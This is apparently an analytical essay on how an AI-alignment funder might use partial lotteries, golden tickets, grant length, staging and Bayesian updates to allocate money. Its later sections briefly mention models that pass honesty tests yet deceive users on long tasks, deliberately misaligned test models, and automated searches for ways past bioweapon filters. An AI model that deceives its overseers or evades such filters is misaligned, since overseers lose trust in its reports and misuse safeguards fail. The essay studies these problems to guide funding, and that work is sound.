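Suppose five proposals have estimates of 8.5, 7.2, 7.0, 6.8 and 5.0, each plausibly wrong by up to 0.5 either way. With three grants, the funding line is at 7.0, the third-highest estimate. The first proposal is funded outright because its interval starts at 8.0, and the last is rejected because its interval ends at 5.5. The other three have intervals that include 7.0, so they enter a lottery for the two remaining grants, each with a two-in-three chance.

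In both designs, a tiny change in a score can move a proposal into or out of the draw. Using reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that a one-point change in a single review could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. Lotteries are supposed to remove this sensitivity to small differences.

Their alternative is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a proposal's chance rises steadily with its score. The funder first works out each proposal's score, u, for instance by averaging its reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates

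chance = w × u + b

and changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, which is the clipping. The funder chooses the slope w. A small w makes the draw more nearly equal, while a large w makes it more like an ordinary ranking. The number b is the same for every proposal, and the funder sets it so that the chances add up to the number of grants.

In Goldberg and colleagues' example, four proposals compete for two grants, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, for instance, would become −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping these to between 0 and 1 gives funding chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to two. The weakest proposal is rejected, the strongest is certain to be funded, and a lottery between the middle two decides the other grant.

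To make the draw, the funder can lay the chances end to end along a line of length two. The second proposal covers 0 to 0.2, the third covers 0.2 to 1, and the fourth covers 1 to 2. The funder then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and funds the proposals at that point and one unit further along. A draw of 0.15 selects the second and fourth proposals, and a draw of 0.6 selects the third and fourth.

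The next table shows what happens if a reviewer changes their mind and the second proposal's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. It compares the new method with a uniform draw from all proposals scoring at least 0.45.

| Score | Uniform draw, before | Uniform draw, after | Clipped Linear Lottery, before | Clipped Linear Lottery, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4, rising to 0.5 | 0% | 67% | 20% | 30% |
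| 0.7 | 100% | 67% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

To keep its decisions stable, the funder sometimes passes over a higher-scoring proposal for a lower-scoring one. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the method keeps the resulting loss close to the smallest possible. If a funder accepts 8% of proposals, no equally stable rule could reduce the worst-case loss by more than 8%. The method assumes that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in quality, so that the step from 0.4 to 0.5 is as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

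### Whether a funder ever needs to randomise

A lottery can't improve the expected result for a funder who has a complete probability model, meaning one that assigns a probability to every level of quality, given the reviews. Goldberg and colleagues prove this in their 2025 paper. Every possible set of grants has an expected value under the model. A lottery picks one of those sets at random, so its expected value is an average of theirs and can't be higher than that of the best set, which the funder could choose directly.

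The two theory projects from the scoring form had expected gains of 0.20 and 0.14 points. Tossing a coin between them yields 0.17 on average, while always choosing the first yields 0.20. The coin toss lowers the expected gain unless the two projects' gains are exactly equal. The Swiss method relies on a model of this kind, so under the method's own assumptions the foundation could skip the draw.

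The proof no longer applies if the funder can't assign probabilities, a situation economists call "Knightian uncertainty". Goldberg and colleagues designed MERIT for this case. It also starts with an interval for each proposal, which could run from the lowest reviewer's score to the highest. If two intervals overlap, MERIT treats the order of the two proposals as unknown. It sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the worst ranking that the intervals allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose interval is entirely higher. Because MERIT uses only the order of the intervals, it suits a funder who doesn't trust the scores as exact numbers.

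If a funder has one grant and two overlapping proposals, always picking the first means missing the better proposal whenever that is the second. A coin toss picks the better proposal half the time, whichever it is, so it has the better worst case. In simulations based on real reviews, MERIT did about as well as older methods when a standard probability model was correct, and better than them in the worst case.

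Deep disagreement about alignment may create this kind of uncertainty. One reviewer may give a project a 1% chance of success and another 15% because they have different ideas of what a solution would look like. There is no record of past successes to show whose estimates to trust, so a funder could reasonably say that it has a range of probabilities rather than a single estimate.

But the funder in the example has already assigned probabilities of 70% and 30% to the two camps' premises, which is a harder judgement than most single proposals require. It would be strange to do that and then refuse to average two reviewers' estimates of a proof. Guarding against the worst case also has the usual drawback of ambiguity aversion. For this funder, the better reasons for a draw are practical. A draw saves reviewers' and applicants' time, and it gives up very little when the estimates are close.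 It also makes it easier to measure later what the grants achieved, because the winners and losers were alike to begin with.

### Golden tickets

Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a golden ticket, which funds one proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets for its 2027 budget year. Supporters think that averaging scores leads panels to reject proposals that only one well-informed reviewer favours. Such proposals are common. Wang notes that in four sections of a Swiss call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

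*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes two versions of the scheme, in which reviewers use their tickets either before or after the panel meets. Reviewers who choose beforehand can't be influenced by other people's opinions, but they may use a ticket on something the panel would have funded anyway. Choosing afterwards lets them rescue a proposal that is about to lose, though they may hesitate once they know that everyone else dislikes it. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to explain why the panel would reject the proposal and why it still deserves money. He also warns that few projects win only because of a ticket, so a funder would need many years to measure the effect.

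According to Franzoni and Veugelers, simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest that golden tickets, and in some cases partial lotteries, may help avoid penalizing novel proposals. One likely reason for the difference is that a lottery helps only proposals that reach the draw, while a golden ticket can also fund one that most reviewers would have excluded. These simulations examine which proposals win funding, and a novel proposal that wins may still fail. *Silicon Reviewers* proposes a more ambitious test, in which AI agents trained on past reviews would imitate a panel under different rules, but so far it outlines only a framework.

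Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, comparing rules for picking out the ones that other researchers later cited most. One rule favoured papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, measured by the gap between the two highest scores after adjusting for the average score. Another took the papers with the highest average scores.

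When selection was limited to a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, the papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as choosing at random. In a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, having one reviewer who rated the paper above the acceptance bar made almost no difference.

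This evidence comes from a field close to alignment and suggests that a funder with a little extra money should usually fund the next proposals on the list. But Wang didn't observe anyone using a real ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket may think harder about using it than about giving a score, and may know something they can't express in a score. Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters of tickets hope for a few great successes. Wang couldn't find citation records for about three in ten of the rejected papers.

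The funder in the example needs golden tickets less than most funders do, because its three advisers already control delegated budgets of $10 million each. If it still wants to try the tickets, it could give five reviewers one each, worth up to $200,000. That would risk at most $1 million on a method with no proven benefit.

### Credit for disagreement

A funder could instead keep one ranking but add points for disagreement. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) investigated whether scientists would want this. Experienced biomedical researchers saw the titles and abstracts of real grants, each with 30 invented review scores, their average and a measure of their spread, and ranked the projects four at a time. Because the scores were random, Carson and colleagues could work out how much weight the researchers gave to each feature.

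The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for each additional unit of variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose four reviewers all give one proposal 6 out of 9, so it averages 6.0 with no variance. Another proposal gets 9, 8, 3 and 3. It averages 5.75, but its variance of 7.69 earns a credit of 0.77 points, which raises its score to 6.52 and ranks it above the first.

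Researchers liked disagreement among reviewers more when the project was close to their own field. They liked panels split into two opposed groups no more than other panels whose scores varied as much. A second group of researchers tended to cut disputed projects when they had to reduce a budget, but added few disputed ones when the budget grew. Applying the specialists' preferences to sets of real and invented scores would have reversed about 10% of funding decisions, compared with 5% for everyone's preferences.

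The experiment shows what scientists would choose, but they could be wrong about which projects succeed. Other evidence on whether disputed projects do well is mixed. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American energy-research agency, tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about, and a study that Wang cites found no significant harm to short-term performance. In Wang's own test, rejected papers with the most disputed scores did clearly worse than those with the best average scores, and not clearly better than papers drawn at random. That test is too harsh to judge the scientists' approach, because they would only add a little credit for disagreement to the average score.

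A lone critic also raises the variance, just as a lone enthusiast does. A proposal with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 has an average of 5.5 and a variance of 6.75, so its total would be 6.18, which beats the proposal that everyone gave 6. Lowering a score can even raise a proposal's total. A proposal with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 2 totals 8.17, but if the critic lowers the 2 to a 1, it totals 8.20.

An alignment funder that uses the scoring form already has a better way to credit disagreement than rewarding variance. Suppose two reviewers agree that a proof is unlikely to work, but one thinks it would matter far more if it did. The form records that reviewer's opinion as a high value, which raises the average expected gain. Adding credit for variance would count the opinion twice.

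### Where a draw fits in alignment funding

Calls for alignment research proposals reject most applicants, so many decisions must be close. The table uses UK AISI's figures for the Alignment Project and Manifund's for two smaller programmes. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them.

| Call | Applications | Passed an earlier stage | Funded | Share of applications funded |
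|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 shortlisted | 60 | Under 8% |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 91 endorsed by reviewers | 33 | 6% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | Over 100 | Not published | 8 | Under 8% |

The Alignment Project made most of its rejections before the shortlist, and shortlisted applicants had about a 59% chance of funding. Staff and experts had put a lot of work into each proposal by the final stage, so a lottery then would have ignored what they had learned. A lottery would make more sense for the last few places on the shortlist, when reviewers know less about each proposal and more proposals are nearly tied.

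The grantmaking.ai round was better suited to a draw. Its grants averaged about $30,000, and Manifund's *grantmaking ai* lists three reviewers, who had about two weeks between the priority deadline and the final decisions. Funding all 91 endorsed projects at that average would have cost about $2.8 million, but the round had $1 million. A draw with equal odds would have given each project a 36% chance. The reviewers could also have funded their 15 clear favourites and drawn the other 18 grants from the remaining 76 projects without ranking them.

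Small grants suit a lottery because comparing proposals carefully costs too much for what it gains. Spending 1% of a $30,000 grant on review pays for perhaps a few hours of an expert's time, while 1% of $100 million pays for a team to investigate for months. That investigation is worth funding even if it only slightly raises the chance of a good decision.

Luck also averages out over many grants, whereas in a single draw for $100 million, one unlucky result would decide the whole year's funding. Suppose the funder's staff have 40 theory proposals that they can't tell apart and money for 20 grants of $100,000, which is $2 million of the $19 million they allocate to theory. If half the proposals would turn out well, a draw will pick between 8 and 12 of the good ones about 89% of the time.

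For the same reason, the funder shouldn't choose between agendas by lottery. It can divide its budget between them, so it doesn't have to pick one. Suppose it gave all $100 million to the empirical agenda with a 70% chance and to the foundational agenda with a 30% chance. Each agenda's average share would look sensible, but with c = 50 the overall chance of success would be about 50%. Dividing the money 71/29 would give 66%, and even funding the empirical agenda alone would give 60.5%.

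A lottery between agendas would also let the funder avoid saying what it believes. Near-ties within an agenda are different because reviewers have already given their opinions and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

A draw also takes no account of how projects fit together, which is a weakness even for small grants. According to 虎嗅网, some philosophers of science object that a project's value depends on the methods it relies on and the existing questions it answers, and that a lottery makes no use of experts' ability to judge these. In a draw for theory grants, for example, five winners might all extend the same proof about debate. The staff can prevent this by sorting the close proposals into topics first and drawing a set number from each.

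### Keeping harmful projects out

Times Higher Education reported in 2021 that the first funders to use lotteries worried about funding a terrible project by chance and reading in the newspapers that they had gambled with research money. An alignment funder has a more serious worry, because a project that speeds up AI capabilities could do harm even if the research succeeds. A quality threshold may not exclude such a project, since a proposal can pass because it is excellent capabilities research.

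Golden tickets increase this risk, since one enthusiastic reviewer can overrule four who see a danger. Credit for disagreement may increase it too. If a reviewer gives a proposal the lowest score because it is dangerous, that score also increases the variance, and the credit for variance restores some of the points the proposal lost. Reviewers should therefore report possible harm separately, and neither a ticket nor a high score should override the report.

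The funder has to decide how many objections should block a proposal. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each notices a real danger 70% of the time and wrongly sees a danger in 5% of safe proposals. If one objection is enough, the panel blocks almost every dangerous proposal but also 23% of the safe ones. If two are required, the panel still blocks 97% of the dangerous proposals and only 2% of the safe ones.

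Reviewers who share a blind spot will do worse than that, so at least one of them should know capabilities research well. When only one reviewer objects, staff can ask why and decide before the draw. Taking a grant away after the draw would be much harder to justify.

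## Setting the length, freedom and stages of grants

Once the funder has chosen whom to support, it has to decide how long to pay them, how far they may depart from their proposals and when it may end the grant. A theorist on a one-year grant will probably avoid a problem that needs three years, even if their winning proposal was bold. But a funder that guarantees five years of salary may pay for four more years of work on an idea that failed in the first.

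### Two ways of funding biologists

The best-known evidence on grant terms comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, with similar scientists who relied on the NIH. It describes the two sets of terms as follows.

| | HHMI investigator | Standard NIH grant |
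|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years | Three years |
| What the money is for | The scientist's research, which may change direction | A particular project |
| First review | Lenient | Like any other review |
| If the funder does not renew | Two more years of reduced support | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from eminent scientists | Written comments of varying quality |

HHMI was lenient at its first review. About 15% of 71 investigators left the programme then, and 28% of the rest left at the second review. A scientist's recent output predicted the second decision but not the first. NIH and HHMI terms have both become longer since. According to the blog Nintil, the standard NIH grant now runs for about five years and an HHMI term for seven. HHMI also renews more than 80% of its appointments, so investigators typically keep its support for about 16 years.

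A project grant can leave some freedom too, if the scientist accepts the risk. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, succeeded within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize. He wrote afterwards that he would have lost his NIH funding if he hadn't produced strong data in time.

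### Tolerating early failure and rewarding late success

Gustavo Manso had already developed a theory of why terms like HHMI's might encourage bolder research. Suppose a theorist can extend an old proof, which yields a result in 60% of years, or try a new method, which has a 20% chance of working in its first year. If the new method works, it has a 90% chance of yielding another result in the second year. If it fails, the theorist can go back to the old proof. Results from the new method would be worth far more to the field.

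If the funder renews only people who have a result after one year, the theorist should choose the old proof, which gives a 60% chance of renewal, compared with 20% for the new method. If the funder pays for both years and rewards a result in the second, the new method is better, with a 66% chance of the reward compared with 60%.

Rewarding success matters as well as tolerating early failure, because a theorist whose pay never depended on results would have less reason to work hard on either method. The funder also has to bind itself to keep paying after a failed first year. Stopping may seem sensible at that point, but a theorist who expects it will choose the old proof from the start. In Manso's theory, prompt feedback also helps, because people waste less time on hopeless ideas. NIH researchers seem to have good reason to fear early failure, since Azoulay and Greenblatt found that riskier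 projects won fewer renewals.

### Whether HHMI's terms made the difference

Azoulay and colleagues had no data on HHMI's runners-up, so they compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Even before their appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in their field, against 3.7 for the prize-winners. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of appointment from publications, funding and personal details. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, gave more weight to prize-winners who resembled the investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed.

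By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. Appointed scientists also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier paper. Their later papers shared fewer keywords with their earlier work, which suggests that they moved to new topics. The evidence that those topics were new to science as a whole is weaker, because the effect was small and, with some of the methods, could not be distinguished from chance.

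The Nintil critic doubts that HHMI's terms caused all of this. HHMI's judges studied each finalist's plans in depth and may have seen promise that publication counts miss. The researchers' model of who won an appointment explained only 16% of the variation. The critic compares HHMI to someone who can tell skilled fund managers from lucky ones with the same record. The skilled managers keep doing well whatever terms they work under, while the lucky ones fall back to the average.

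Azoulay and colleagues reply that, after weighting, the two groups were on similar paths before the appointments, and that talent alone would not explain why the investigators failed more often. The second reply is stronger, but they concede that the judges may have picked people who were about to take risks anyway. They also argue that universities made the nominations, so bold scientists could not simply put themselves forward. The critic answers that universities knew what kind of person HHMI wanted.

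The size of the effect is uncertain too. A simpler before-and-after comparison puts the gain in the most-cited papers at about 44%. Azoulay and colleagues prefer 97% because the simpler method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. The critic thinks the larger figure is more exposed to earlier trends. Neither figure is precise, and the standard error on the 97% estimate allows for a true effect anywhere from about 23% to 215%.

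HHMI investigators also had more money, which could explain their results instead. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues reply that this comparison is unfair if good ideas are scarce, and that their findings on new topics depend less on how much people produced. The NIH's own award for bold individuals, the Director's Pioneer Award, raises the same doubt. The critic describes an evaluation in which experts rated the work of 35 winners above that of comparable NIH grantees. But the same money spent on randomly chosen standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total.

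An alignment funder has less reason to count papers, since ten ordinary papers can't replace a method that works. It should still ask what the money for each generous grant would have achieved if split among several smaller ones.

We also don't know whether HHMI's terms would suit ordinary scientists. Azoulay and colleagues point out that HHMI considers only people of exceptional promise, and that its feedback takes eminent scientists a lot of time. They warn that the quality of the feedback might fall if the programme expanded drastically. Alignment funders would run into this problem quickly, because their staff are already overstretched and few people can judge a proof about debate.

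### What longer grants change elsewhere

European Research Council grants last five years and average about €2 million, according to *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022). In the later, published version of the study, Veugelers and colleagues found that winning a grant did not lead established scientists to produce more highly novel work. Early-career winners did produce more of it than unsuccessful applicants, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants began producing less.

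*The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) followed applicants to the European Research Council for up to nine years. Those just above the funding line published no more papers, and no better ones, than those just below it. In chemistry, medicine and a few other fields, winners as a whole did gain, apparently because the top-ranked applicants did. The study had no good measure of whether the grants encouraged risky research.

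Rejected applicants near the funding cutoff seem to have found money elsewhere, which may explain why getting the grant made so little difference. Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study of scientists in the former Soviet Union when almost no other funding was available. An individual cash grant led to about two more papers over three years and kept people in science longer.

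All these programmes change several terms at once. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated length from money by asking 4,175 American professors about imaginary grants. Each professor saw a random offer of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and chose from a list of five the two most important changes it would allow. Longer grants made professors less likely to choose working faster, and made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Larger grants led professors to favour expanding existing projects over trying new directions. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing an option by only one or two percentage points.

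In a second exercise, the professors said how much money they would give up for a longer grant. The average was about $57,000 for each extra year, or 7% of a typical offer. Myers and Tham assume that a researcher values a grant of A dollars over D years in proportion to

A^0.77 × D^0.23

By this formula, $1 million over two years is worth as much to a researcher as about $760,000 over five years. Giving researchers longer to spend the same money therefore benefits them, but only modestly.

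Only about 3% of the professors the researchers emailed completed the survey, and people may behave differently with real money. The result on tenure still matters for alignment. An untenured professor may face a performance review too soon for a longer grant to help, but an independent theorist may have no employer and rely on the grant for their whole salary. A longer grant gives that theorist some of the security that tenure gives a professor, so it could encourage risk-taking more than the survey suggests, though nobody has tested this. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms mostly influence who applies, which could help a funder attract theorists from secure jobs.

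### Funding people or projects

The Nintil critic points out that few programmes fund purely people or purely projects. HHMI asks for research plans, and NIH reviewers may consider an applicant's reputation. A funder can therefore combine the two approaches and decide how much freedom to give researchers.

Giving grantees complete freedom could change the split between agendas that the funder in the example chose deliberately. Of 21 Pioneer Award winners in an early evaluation, seven had changed what they planned to study. If a third of the $29 million for theory moved to experiments, the split would become about 81/19. The funder can let theorists change their question or method without permission, as long as they consult the staff before leaving the agenda or starting work that might speed up AI capabilities.

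A theorist who decides that their agenda is hopeless has learned something the funder needs to know, and shouldn't lose their salary for saying so. The funder could let them finish the grant on an empirical project, and count the money as empirical when it next sets each agenda's share of funding.

### Paying in stages

In a staged grant, later payments depend on the project meeting conditions along the way. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, commonly pay increasing amounts as a project passes its milestones. Franzoni and Veugelers explain that staging works best for projects that can start small, run quick tests or set clear milestones. They think it is rare in science partly because much research needs expensive equipment and substantial effort.

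Suppose the funder's staff are considering ten empirical projects that would each cost $5 million to complete. Two of the projects are sound, but nobody knows which. Funding all ten would take nearly all of the $51 million the staff allocate to that agenda and cost $25 million for each sound project. The staff could instead pay for an early test of every project, as part of its $5 million, and complete only those that pass. An 80% reliable test passes 80% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones. The table shows the average cost of each sound project completed.

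| Cost of each early test | 80% reliable | 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $12.1 million | $20.7 million |
| $3 million | $22.8 million | $32.3 million |

Staging grants halves the cost if the tests used to decide which projects continue are cheap and reliable, but it is worse than funding everything if they are expensive and unreliable. Even with the better test, funders would stop one sound project in five.

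Much empirical alignment work could begin with a cheap first stage. A team can test a deception probe on one existing model and see whether it beats a simpler classifier. Theory is also cheap to start, but its early tests are less reliable. A theorist who has no proof after six months may be close to one or may have chosen an impossible problem, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which.

Staging also conflicts with Manso's advice, because grantees who may lose their money after six months will want an easy first milestone. The Nintil critic makes a similar objection to Vilkkumaa and colleagues, who use a model to recommend starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. In their model the set of projects is fixed, but scientists may never propose slow projects if they expect them to be stopped early. There is some evidence for this concern even in venture capital, where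 a study cited by Azoulay and colleagues found that start-ups were more innovative when their investors tolerated failure.

The funder can reduce the conflict by staging the project's budget but not the salaries. If a probe fails its test, the team loses the money for scaling it up but keeps its pay for another six months to try something else.

### Resolution's $160 million and grants of $15,000

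Coefficient Giving staged its grant to Resolution, with a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, not on a test of the research. When Resolution announced the grant, it mentioned no theorem that its researchers had to prove first. It said it would use the money to speed up progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so an important negative result would count as a success.

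The condition on computing power makes sense because nobody yet knows how much useful theory AI systems can produce. The hiring condition is riskier, since an organisation that receives money only when it hires has a reason to lower its standards. A funder could ask an outside researcher to review the early hires. It could also set a date after which it will spend any unclaimed money elsewhere.

About two-thirds of the $160 million is in the base, which limits what Coefficient Giving can save if the research goes badly. But a small first payment might not have attracted the critical mass of leading researchers that Resolution wants, since they may not leave secure jobs for an organisation with one year's money. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several funders once it has shown success with partly automated theory and experiments. Like HHMI's investigators, its researchers therefore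 have a strong incentive to succeed eventually, even though they have room for early failures.

The decision took six weeks, as long as an HHMI review, while an NIH application took at least three months. Six weeks is very quick for a grant whose base alone would use nearly four years of the example funder's theory money. Speed is easier to justify when the funder can stop without losing much money, so a smaller funder copying this schedule should keep more of the grant conditional.

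Most alignment grants are far smaller. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports an award of $412,500 over two years for work on making AI agents safer. The first 60 grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project average no more than about £450,000, and Manifund's regrantors give about $15,000 per grant.

The money in Resolution's grant could fund more than 10,000 grants of $15,000. Small, quick grants can reach unknown people with untested ideas, and the professors in Myers and Tham's study were more likely to explore new directions when the hypothetical grant was small. But $15,000 pays for only a few months' work. Someone who lives on a series of such grants has to show results even more often than an NIH grantee, which discourages work on problems that take a long time to solve.

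Small grants therefore work better as a first stage than as a way to make a living. The funder has already considered awarding 20 theory grants of $100,000 by lottery. It could promise in advance to offer the best five recipients another $600,000 each over three years, a total of $3 million, and choose them before the first grants run out.

### When transformative AI may be a few years away

HHMI's investigators began to outperform the comparison group only four or five years after their appointment. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a funder that copied HHMI's terms would fund the early years and miss most of the benefit.

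Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes further alignment research irrelevant. Work that pays off after two years has a 56% chance of being in time, and work that pays off after five years has a 24% chance. The slower work must be worth about 2.4 times as much to justify the same spending. If the annual chance is 10%, the slower work must be worth only about 1.4 times as much.

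Longer grants may also slow people down. Myers and Tham estimate that extending a grant from two years to five makes professors about five percentage points less likely to choose working faster as one of their main changes. Resolution, which thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, plans to spend heavily on researchers and computing power to work faster than academics.

One-year grants are still not a good idea. For a funder who expects transformative AI in about three years, a three-year grant covers nearly all the time that matters, so it gives a theorist almost complete security. One-year grants would take up part of that time with applications and push researchers towards results they could show by the next deadline.

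A longer promise can also cost less than it appears to. The funder could promise five years of support, pay one year at a time and reserve the right to stop, with six months' notice, if AI systems take over the work. Poor results would not end the funding, so theorists would have no reason to avoid problems they might fail to solve.

Longer grants make the funder slower to redirect its money. If every grant ran for five years, only about $20 million of the $100 million would become available for new grants each year, compared with $33 million under three-year grants. Because the date of transformative AI is so uncertain, three-year grants with a chance of renewal are a reasonable compromise for theorists.

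### Terms for three kinds of grantee

The terms below are a judgement based on this evidence, and no funder has tested them on alignment researchers. The theorist gets the most protection from early review because early tests of theory are the least reliable. The new team gets a short first stage because it can test its idea cheaply. The large organisation gets secure base funding because it has to recruit.

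| Terms | Foundational theorist | New empirical team | Large laboratory-style organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years, with six months' extra pay if the funder does not renew | Six months, then two more years if the test succeeds | Three years for the base; extra money as the organisation grows |
| Freedom | Any question or method within the agenda | Any method, but the same question until the first test | Its own choice of projects and staff, within agreed limits on work that could speed up capabilities |
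| Milestones | No required results in the first two years; a yearly discussion with two specialists | A test on an existing model, with the pass mark fixed beforehand | Hiring and computing needs for extra money; an outside review of the research after two years |
| Acceptable failure | The proof fails, and the theorist explains where | The method does no better than a simpler one, and the team publishes the result | A main line of research fails, and the organisation publishes the reason and moves its staff to other work |
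| Reason to stop early | The theorist has stopped working on the agenda and won't discuss it | The team changes the test after seeing the result | The organisation hires weak researchers to unlock money or hides negative results |

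## Checking results and changing the shares

If a deception probe does no better than a simpler classifier, the funder can end that grant and pay for another empirical project. But one failed probe is weak evidence about whether findings on current models apply to later ones. To change the 71/29 split, the funder needs evidence about the agendas themselves, and needs it before the advanced systems exist.

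### What can count as evidence

Papers and benchmark scores are the easiest results to track, but both can rise while an agenda makes no progress. AI tools help people write more papers, and more capable models do better on most tests. Suppose this year's models score 80% on an honesty test and next year's score 90%. If next year's models would have scored 88% without any honesty training, the training added only two of the ten points. The funder should therefore ask for the same model's scores with and without the agenda's method.

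Even that comparison may not be enough. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that AI agents assigned to improve alignment benchmark scores raised them for all ten kinds of failure they tackled, without making the models less capable. But if an AI system can raise these scores on request, both camps should expect them to rise, so a further rise can't settle the dispute. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

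Predictions registered in advance are better evidence because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 for testing the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, it aimed to have its own method of finding ways past them, at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It stated moderate confidence that it would meet the goal. In October it reported success, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September. Although this goal concerned misuse, an alignment team could also specify a date, a comparison and its confidence in advance. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, which weakens the evidence.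 A prediction helps a funder most when a rival camp expected something else and an outsider decides who was right.

Investigating deliberately misaligned models is perhaps the closest thing to a test that both camps might accept. Researchers train a model to misbehave, and others try to find out how. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to evaluate a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. AI agents with the tool outperformed the baselines at investigating the misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

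Theorists can fairly object that the researchers planted the flaw and so knew what a correct answer looked like. A superhuman model that developed bad goals on its own might hide them in ways nobody had thought of. The test would be more convincing if theorists designed the misaligned model and both camps agreed beforehand on what result would change their minds.

Another sign of progress is that outsiders use an agenda's results. A company that adopts a method stands to lose something if it fails, so adoption is harder to fake than a benchmark score. But companies mostly adopt what helps their present products, which favours the empirical agenda. Influence on ideas is harder to assess. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said, as a personal opinion, that many ideas from its Agent Foundations team had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That may be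 true, but people can discuss an idea for years without making any system safer.

Praise from critics is stronger evidence that a result is good than praise from supporters. Suppose supporters praise 90% of a camp's good results and 80% of its poor ones, while critics praise 30% of the good ones and 5% of the poor ones. A supporter's praise then barely changes the odds that a result is good, while a critic's praise multiplies them by six. If a critic doesn't praise a result, that is much weaker evidence against it, particularly when the critic has had only a few hours to understand the work.

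### Working the update

Suppose the theorists predict that, within a year, a model that has passed the agreed honesty tests and probes will be found to deceive its users on long tasks. The funder appoints a judge. The funder's advisers agree that such a failure has a 50% chance of appearing if the foundational premise is true and a 10% chance if it isn't.

In 100 such situations, the foundational premise would be true in 30, and the failure would appear in 15 of those and in 7 of the other 70. If the funder sees the failure, its credence in the foundational agenda should therefore rise from 30% to 15/22, or 68%. If no failure appears, 78 situations remain and the premise is true in 15 of them, so credence should fall to 19%. The table shows the resulting splits, with the empirical share first.

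| Result | Chance of this result | Credence in the foundational agenda | c = 20 | c = 50 | c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 30% | 58/42 | 71/29 | 100/0 |
| Failure appears | 22% | 68% | 42/58 | 31/69 | 0/100 |
| No failure | 78% | 19% | 64/36 | 86/14 | 100/0 |

Under the share formula, a result that is r times as likely under one premise as under the other moves (c/2) ln(r) million dollars, unless one agenda already has everything. With c = 50, the failure (r = 5) moves $40 million and its absence (r = 1.8) moves $15 million.

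The test is worth running even though it will probably find nothing. Having the result before setting the year's shares would raise the funder's chance of success from 66.3% to 69.8% on average. Without the test, the funder would need to add about $11 million to its budget to gain as much.

The advisers should settle the probabilities before anyone knows the result, because afterwards each camp has a reason to revise them. If the failure appears, empirical researchers might say that such failures are fairly common and had a 30% chance of appearing even if their own premise is true. The split would then move only to 58/42. If the failure doesn't appear, theorists might say they expect trouble mainly in far more capable systems, and lower their chance of seeing it this year from 50% to 20%. With the other camp's chance still at 10%, only about $3 million should then move.

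The funder also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two companies might report the failure in models they trained in much the same way. If the funder treated the reports as independent, its credence in the foundational agenda would rise to 91% and it would give theory the whole budget.

### Moving slowly and keeping an option open

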